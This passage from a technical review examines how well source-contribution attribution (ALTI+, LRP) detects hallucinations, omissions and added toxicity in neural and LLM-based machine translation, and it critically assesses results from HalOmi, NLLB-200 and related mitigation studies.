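Log-probability was the most consistent of the methods that use only the translation model. Its hallucination scores ranged from 59 to 95 across directions, while those of ALTI+ ranged from 36 for English–Russian to 97 for English–German. A score of 36 means hallucinations usually had a higher source contribution than better translations. This may partly be noise, because a direction could have as few as four or five hallucinated sentences (about 3%). ALTI+ matched log-probability in the low-resource directions and did better on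 Spanish–Yoruba (66 against 60), so it did worse only in high-resource languages.

Dale and colleagues chose some sentences for annotation at random and others because detectors, including ALTI+ and log-probability, rated them as suspicious. Hallucinations that all of these detectors miss are therefore probably under-represented. But the selection also brought in correct translations with a low source contribution, which count against ALTI+. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

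A detector based on attention weights scored an average of 53 on hallucinations, close to chance. In most attention heads, about 75% of the weight went to the end-of-sentence token, which fits the earlier finding that attention weights are a poor measure of what the model uses from the source.

HalOmi also confirms the doubts about induced errors. Dale and colleagues produced a second set of translations after scaling down the output of every cross-attention layer to 30%. On these, ALTI+ scored 83 for detecting hallucinations and log-probability 72. On natural translations, ALTI+ scored 74 and log-probability 79. Scaling down cross-attention directly weakens what the decoder receives from the source, so it favours ALTI+, which measures source contribution. The ranking still reversed between the two sets when the researchers matched them by type of error and translation direction.

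### Omissions and individual words

A model can leave out half a sentence and still base every word it writes on the source, so source contribution doesn't help detect omissions. The HalOmi study introduced a version that measures how much the model used each source token. In the example below, the model translates three source tokens with two output tokens.

| | Source A | Source B | Source C | Total |
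|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Output 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.10 |

The average of the row totals is the usual source contribution, 0.55. The average of the column totals is the omission score, 0.37. Token C's low total suggests that the translation leaves it out. The omission score was the best method in the HalOmi study for finding omissions in translations that had no hallucinations, although OTTAWA later did slightly better.

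Both averages come from the same grand total, so the omission score equals the source contribution multiplied by the number of output tokens and divided by the number of source tokens (0.55 × 2/3). Published examples fit this relationship. When the model copied the one-word sentence "Kemet." unchanged, both scores were 0.69. When it dropped the second of two sentences, the source contribution was 0.56 and the omission score was 0.29. The omission score therefore partly reflects how short a translation is. Huang and colleagues note that omissions in HalOmi are often translations that ended too early. Comparing lengths might also catch these, but the HalOmi study did not test this.

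The totals for individual tokens can also locate errors within a sentence. ALTI+ found hallucinated words better than log-probability did, with an average AUC of 78 against 70, and 87 against 73 in high-resource languages. The two methods tied at 78 for omitted words. The reversal for hallucinations supports the view that averaging discards useful information. In one HalOmi example, annotators marked two words of a Spanish translation as hallucinated, but the translation's source contribution was 0.64, the same as that of a correct translation.

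Dale and colleagues observed that token scores are biased by position. ALTI+ tends to flag the ends of words, where the model is mostly finishing a word it has started, while log-probability tends to flag the beginnings of words and sentences, where the model has more options. Combining the two gave better results than either alone.

### Patterns within the source contribution

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, challenge the idea that hallucinations have a low source contribution. They induced hallucinations in an English–Chinese model by misspelling or capitalising words in the source sentence, or by inserting a token at its start. Using LRP, the older method for separating source from prefix, they found that source contribution was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the normal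 translations.

Two other patterns were more informative. When the model hallucinated, it used only a few source tokens, mostly near the start of the sentence, and kept using the same ones for successive output tokens. In a normal translation, the model shifts its focus through the source as it translates different words. Xu and colleagues measured this shift by comparing the source attributions of successive stretches of output.

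They trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on these patterns, using about 1,000 translations of normal and altered sentences, and tested it on natural hallucinations. Its AUC was 91.4 for German–English and 96.5 for English–Chinese. A version with attention weights instead of LRP scores reached 70.1 and 68.6. Without the measure of how little the attributions changed, the AUC fell to 76.6 and 80.0, so that measure provided most of the useful information.

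These results show that a model can draw heavily on the source and still hallucinate, if it draws on the wrong part. They don't directly contradict the ALTI+ results, because the study used a different attribution method, model and type of disturbance. Its classifier also did not use the total source contribution, so the study did not test that total on natural hallucinations. An ALTI+ detector that also measured changes from token to token might catch some hallucinations that an average misses.

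Xu and colleagues also tried a more realistic setting, with 10,000 news sentences and few hallucinations. Of the 20 translations that their classifier rated most suspicious, 45% were hallucinations. Precision rose to 89% when both the classifier and a sentence-similarity model had to mark a translation as suspicious, but together they flagged only nine sentences.

### Translation by language models

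Language models now do much of the translation that dedicated models used to do, and their prompts often include example translations. This makes source contribution harder to interpret, because the model can legitimately draw on the examples as well as the sentence to be translated.

*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) applied ALTI to the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Tower, which is Llama-2 with further training on translation. Each prompt contained five examples, and a larger language model labelled the fully detached hallucinations. For Tower, low source contribution detected these hallucinations with an AUC of 97.3 from German to English and 88.7 from English to Russian. For Llama-2, the AUC from English to Russian was 52.3, barely better than guessing.

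The difference seems to come from the type of hallucination. Tower usually copied one of the examples in the prompt. Given a German sentence about bicycle tyres, it wrote that there were "two beautiful parks nearby", which was the translation in the first example. The source sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as the German side of that example. Llama-2's hallucinations were usually not copies. The high scores for Tower are therefore evidence that ALTI can detect copying from the prompt, but not that it can detect language models' hallucinations in general.

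Zaranis and colleagues also found a lower source contribution when translating from English into German than from German into English. German is a high-resource language, so a lack of training data probably does not fully explain the similar difference with Zulu and Xhosa.

In more recent work on subtler errors, Vasileva and Sim of the translation company Language Weaver report that language models often add a few plausible words to translations. One model translated a sentence about a nuclear missile programme into Dutch and added that the programme was North Korea's. Averaging source contribution over a sentence would make such additions especially hard to find.

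Their detector, partly inspired by ALTI+, flags two or more consecutive output words that a separate alignment model cannot match to the source. On 197 English–Italian translations containing 22 small additions, it found 77% of the additions, but only 22% of the translations it flagged contained one. Most of the false alarms came from imperfect alignment and normal differences in wording, and three were helpful clarifications. Attributions might help separate clarifications from inventions, since a model that expands "NSW" to "New South Wales" should draw on the abbreviation. But computing attributions requires access to the model's internals, which a company that checks finished translations often doesn't have.

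Another approach is to train a separate model to spot errors. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, did this for Sinhala–English and reached an AUC of 97.0. When they removed the Sinhala source or replaced it with a different sentence, performance fell to chance, confirming that the detector used the source. However, they created the errors artificially by editing correct translations, and HalOmi gives good reason to doubt that such results carry over to natural hallucinations.

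### Interpreting a low score

Different failures can produce a low source contribution. In one HalOmi example, the input was a timestamp, with almost nothing to translate, and the model wrote a Spanish sentence about a draft law on social security with a source contribution of 0.23. Tower's sentence about parks came from the prompt, and the German–English model's phrase about friendly staff looks memorised from training. In the test with the unknown-word token, the researchers had disrupted the prefix.

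A low source-contribution score shows that the model relied weakly on the source, but not why. The input may be unusable, the prefix may have steered the model towards a wrong continuation, or the model may never have learned to connect the words of the two languages. To distinguish these causes, researchers have to change the input, the prefix or the training data and check whether the hallucination disappears.

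## Using source contribution to trace toxic translations

Added toxicity is toxic wording in a translation whose source has none. A toxic word can be a mistranslation of a harmless source word, or a hallucination with no counterpart in the source. Costa-jussà and several of her co-authors used ALTI+ to distinguish the two, reasoning that a hallucinated word should have a low source contribution.

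### First examples

*No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper that introduced NLLB-200, applied this reasoning to four words in translations into English.

| Source language | Word in the translation | Source contribution | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolof | An insult, in a sentence about biological clocks | 0.35 | Hallucination |
| Quechua | A vulgar word that completes an idiom | 0.20 | Hallucination |
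| Northern Kurdish | A sexual organ, where the source has "claw" | 0.68 | Mistranslation |
| German | "Nazis" | 0.77 | Correct translation |

The Kurdish word for "claw" clearly contributed to its mistranslation. In the Quechua example, the main contributions came from "pain in the", which the model had already written. The source sentence was about symptomatic treatment, so the whole idiom was wrong. But the last word of a set phrase would probably depend on the words before it even in a correct translation. The paper calls low source contribution a "strong indicator for hallucination", but four selected examples are not enough to support that claim.

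### Toxicity in 164 languages

A larger study needed sentences that lead to toxic translations. FLORES-200, the standard test set for NLLB-200, consists of formal text that rarely leads to them. When native speakers checked translations of the test set into eight languages, they confirmed only five toxic words.

In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2023), Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues therefore used HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 English sentences about demographic groups. Most combine one of 26 templates with one of 30 nouns and one of nearly 600 descriptors, as in "I am a disabled parent." They translated the sentences into 164 languages with a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200. They left out 36 other languages, mostly because their detector could not reliably split the text into words.

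The detector searches each translation for entries from a list of toxic words in the target language. The lists cover profanity, insults, hate speech and sexual terms, and a sentence with one or more matches counts as toxic. None of the English sentences contains a word from the English list, so every match in a translation counts as added toxicity.

Rates ranged from 0% to 5% by language, with a mean of 0.36%, and all but 13 languages were below 1%. The upper limit partly reflects the design, because the researchers removed languages with rates above 5% after finding that some had faulty word lists. Made-up descriptors such as "blicket" had the highest rate (3.0%), followed by terms for sexual orientation (1.5%) and for gender and sex (0.7%). Some of these translations had roughly the right meaning but used a far more offensive word. Languages that the model translates well did not have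 noticeably lower rates (r = −0.06).

Native speakers checked every detection in eight languages. False positives were below 1% in five, although one of the five, Traditional Chinese, had no detections. The rate was 6% for Kinyarwanda, 36% for Western Persian and 59% for Simplified Chinese. Differences between languages may therefore partly reflect the quality of the lists.

The native speakers also checked up to 300 sentences per language in which the detector had found nothing, and fewer than 3% contained toxicity it had missed. But this check counted only unlisted forms of words already on the list, such as plurals, so it gives little evidence about insults that were not on the list in any form. The detector did worse in an earlier test in *No Language Left Behind*, which used a standard set of labelled comments. It found 71% of the toxic comments in English, but an average of only 23%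 after NLLB-200 had translated them into other languages. Some of that drop may have occurred because the translations were milder than the originals.

### Hallucination or mistranslation?

To locate the origin of a toxic word, Costa-jussà and colleagues paired it with the source word that had the largest ALTI+ contribution. That source word was part of the descriptor in 75.6% of toxic sentences, part of the template in 17.4%, and the noun in 7.0%.

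The pattern varied widely by language. In Luo and Yoruba, which both had toxicity rates above 2%, most toxic words were paired with the template, almost always with "worst", as in "I think disabled parents are the worst." This suggests that the model kept translating "worst" the same way. The translation could be a consistent error, or an ordinary word that the lists wrongly include. The native speakers did not check either language.

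The researchers then treated a source contribution below 40% as a sign of likely hallucination, and a higher one as a sign of mistranslation. In one example, the French translation of "I love being chubby" contains a reasonable word for "chubby" followed by a vulgar word with no counterpart in the source. In another, the Catalan translation of "gangly" is an insult. As expected, the vulgar French word had a lower source contribution than the Catalan insult.

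By this rule, 54.4% of the toxic words paired with a descriptor are likely hallucinations. But 45.2% of the non-toxic words paired with a descriptor also have a source contribution below 40%. That is unsurprising, since the mean for all output words was 39.0%. The means for toxic and non-toxic words paired with a descriptor were almost identical, at 40.1% and 40.7%.

The share of toxic words that are hallucinations could therefore be much lower than 54.4%. Suppose that all hallucinated toxic words fall below the threshold, and that mistranslated ones do so as often as non-toxic words (45.2%). Hallucinations would then need to make up only about 17% of the toxic words to produce the observed figure (0.168 + 0.832 × 0.452 = 0.544). Neither assumption is certain, so 17% is an illustration rather than an estimate of the true share.

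Costa-jussà and colleagues chose the 40% threshold for source contribution because it bounds a region where toxicity is especially common, not because it separated known hallucinations from other errors. Using it to argue that hallucination causes toxicity is therefore partly circular. They also applied it to all 164 languages, although source contribution may differ between languages for reasons unrelated to hallucination.

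The pairing rule also doesn't separate the two causes, because it always returns a source word, even for an invented toxic word. If the prefix contributes 0.85 to a toxic word and three source words contribute 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03, the rule pairs the toxic word with the source word that contributes 0.07. The native speakers judged whether each detected word was toxic, but not whether anything in the source corresponded to it. Labels for that correspondence would have tested the threshold directly.

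The statistical tests give limited support to the link between source contribution and toxicity. In 84% of the languages with any toxicity, the median source contribution differed significantly between toxic and non-toxic translations of descriptors. This test detects a difference in either direction, and with hundreds of thousands of sentences per language, even a tiny difference can be significant. The sentences are also far from independent, since each descriptor appears in about 780 of them. A more specific test, of whether source contribution fell below 40% more often in toxic translations than in non-toxic ones, gave a significant result in 59% of languages.

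Across languages, average source contribution and toxicity were uncorrelated (r = 0.02), but differences in grammar and word lists could be hiding an effect within each language. The conclusion in the paper's appendix that low source contribution "may play some small role" in toxic translations fits the evidence better than the abstract's claim that source contribution makes it possible to explain toxicity.

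### Unstable translations

The study's second signal is whether the translation of a descriptor changes when only the noun changes. A model that knows the word "chubby" should translate it in much the same way for a parent, a brother and a veteran. For each descriptor, template and language, the researchers collected the output words paired with the descriptor across the 30 nouns. They measured the variety of these words with Gini impurity:

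Gini impurity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is the proportion of cases in which the model used a particular word.

| Words used across the 30 nouns | Gini impurity |
|---|---|
| The same word every time | 0 |
| One word 20 times, another 10 times | 1 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 0.44 |
| A different word every time | 1 − 30 × (1/30)² = 0.97 |

The researchers counted a translation as unstable if its impurity was above 0.9. That requires at least 11 different words, so switching between a masculine and a feminine form would not be enough.

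Translations that were unstable and had a source contribution below 40% made up 11.0% of all translations and 22.3% of the toxic ones. These flagged translations had a toxicity rate of 0.60%, compared with 0.30% overall, counting only toxic words paired with a descriptor. In 20 languages that the researchers had set aside, the same rule flagged 11.4% of all translations and 22.4% of the toxic ones. The association therefore seems real, but it is weak. More than 99% of the flagged translations had no toxic word paired with the descriptor, and the rule missed more than three quarters of the toxic translations. Costa-jussà and colleagues say they mean the signal "to explain toxicity but not as a detection method".

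Most of the signal seems to come from instability. Based on the percentages in the previous section, low source contribution alone would raise the toxicity rate from 0.30% to only about 0.36%. The two measures may also overlap. When every source word contributes little, small differences determine which one ALTI+ pairs with an output word. The pairings may then vary from sentence to sentence, which would raise the impurity even if the model translated the descriptor consistently.

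Unfamiliar words could explain both signals. When a descriptor is unfamiliar to a model, the model may translate it differently each time and rely more on what it has already written. The high toxicity rate for made-up words fits this explanation. One of them, "doff", often produced toxic translations in the 3.3-billion-parameter model but not in a smaller one. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have treated it as a misspelling of "dof", South African slang for "stupid". That would make the error a mistranslation, even though the source word has no established meaning.

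### Changing the training data

Another way to look for the cause is to change the training data and see whether toxicity falls. The *No Language Left Behind* team examined a sample of potentially toxic training pairs and found that many were misaligned, with toxic words on only one side. A model trained on such pairs could learn to add toxic words to harmless sentences.

In the team's first test of filtering, the number of toxic items fell from 33 to 22 for English–Samoan but rose from 14 to 22 for English–Venetian. The filters also removed pairs for reasons other than toxicity and cut the English–Samoan data by almost half, so the test could not isolate the effect of toxic pairs.

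In a cleaner experiment, Costa-jussà and colleagues trained separate English-to-X models for each of eight target languages on four versions of the data, which differed only in how strictly they were filtered for toxicity. The strictest filter removed every pair with a toxic word on either side. Of the other two filters, one removed pairs with different numbers of toxic words on the two sides, and the other removed pairs only if those numbers differed by more than one. The table shows how many toxic translations the detector found.

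| Target language | No filter | Difference above 1 removed | Any difference removed | All toxicity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1,167 | 1,373 | 129 | 14 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 1,483 | 360 | 0 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 101 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 17 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 7,168 | 6,071 | 966 | 1,182 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 3,029 | 70 | 55 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 1,171 | 247 | 0 |
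| Western Persian | 700 | 844 | 80 | 53 |

Removing pairs with any difference cut total detections by 89%. Translation quality barely changed in most languages. On chrF, which measures the overlap of character sequences with a reference translation, Spanish went from 50.1 to 50.0 and Basque from 50.7 to 50.2. French, however, rose from 46.4 to 62.9 after filtering. Something else may have gone wrong with the unfiltered model, so the drop in French toxicity is less reliable. The mildest filter had inconsistent effects, and detections rose in three languages.

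The filtering result is much stronger causal evidence than the source contributions, because the researchers changed a suspected cause and toxicity fell sharply. Still, it doesn't show whether the toxic words were mistranslations or hallucinations. A model could learn from an unbalanced pair either a wrong translation for a source word or that a toxic word is likely to follow a phrase, and filtering would reduce both. The filter and the evaluation both relied on word lists, so the models may still produce insults that the lists don't contain.

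The experiment used small models for single language pairs rather than NLLB-200, and the researchers did not apply ALTI+ to them. Comparing the source contributions of toxic words before and after filtering would have connected the two parts of the study. For example, if filtering mainly removes mistranslations, the remaining toxic words should have a lower source contribution on average.

### Later methods for removing toxicity

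The group's later methods act during translation, without retraining the model. García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023) introduced *ReSeTOX*, which adjusts the decoder's attention when a detector finds a toxic word, then repeats the prediction. This reduced added toxicity by an average of 57% across 164 languages. The reduction tended to be larger where source contribution was lower, but the correlation was modest for low-resource languages (−0.39) and close to zero for high-resource ones (−0.07). The researchers conclude that ReSeTOX works better on hallucinations than on mistranslations, but this conclusion again assumes that source contribution can separate the two.

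MinTox, which Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, bans the detected word and repeats the search. On HolisticBias it removed 92% of detected toxicity, compared with 43% for ReSeTOX. The new translation isn't always better. In one Catalan example, MinTox replaced an insult with another that was not on the list of toxic words. The paper suggests that much added toxicity arises because models translate rare words badly. MinTox does not use ALTI+ and leaves unsolved the case where the source is already toxic. The paper proposes that attributions could help there by showing which toxic words in the translation have a toxic counterpart in the source.

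*Seamless* (2023), a speech translation project, combined MinTox with filtered training data. More recently, Alastruey and colleagues introduced OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier that covers 1,600 languages, while the word lists cover 200.
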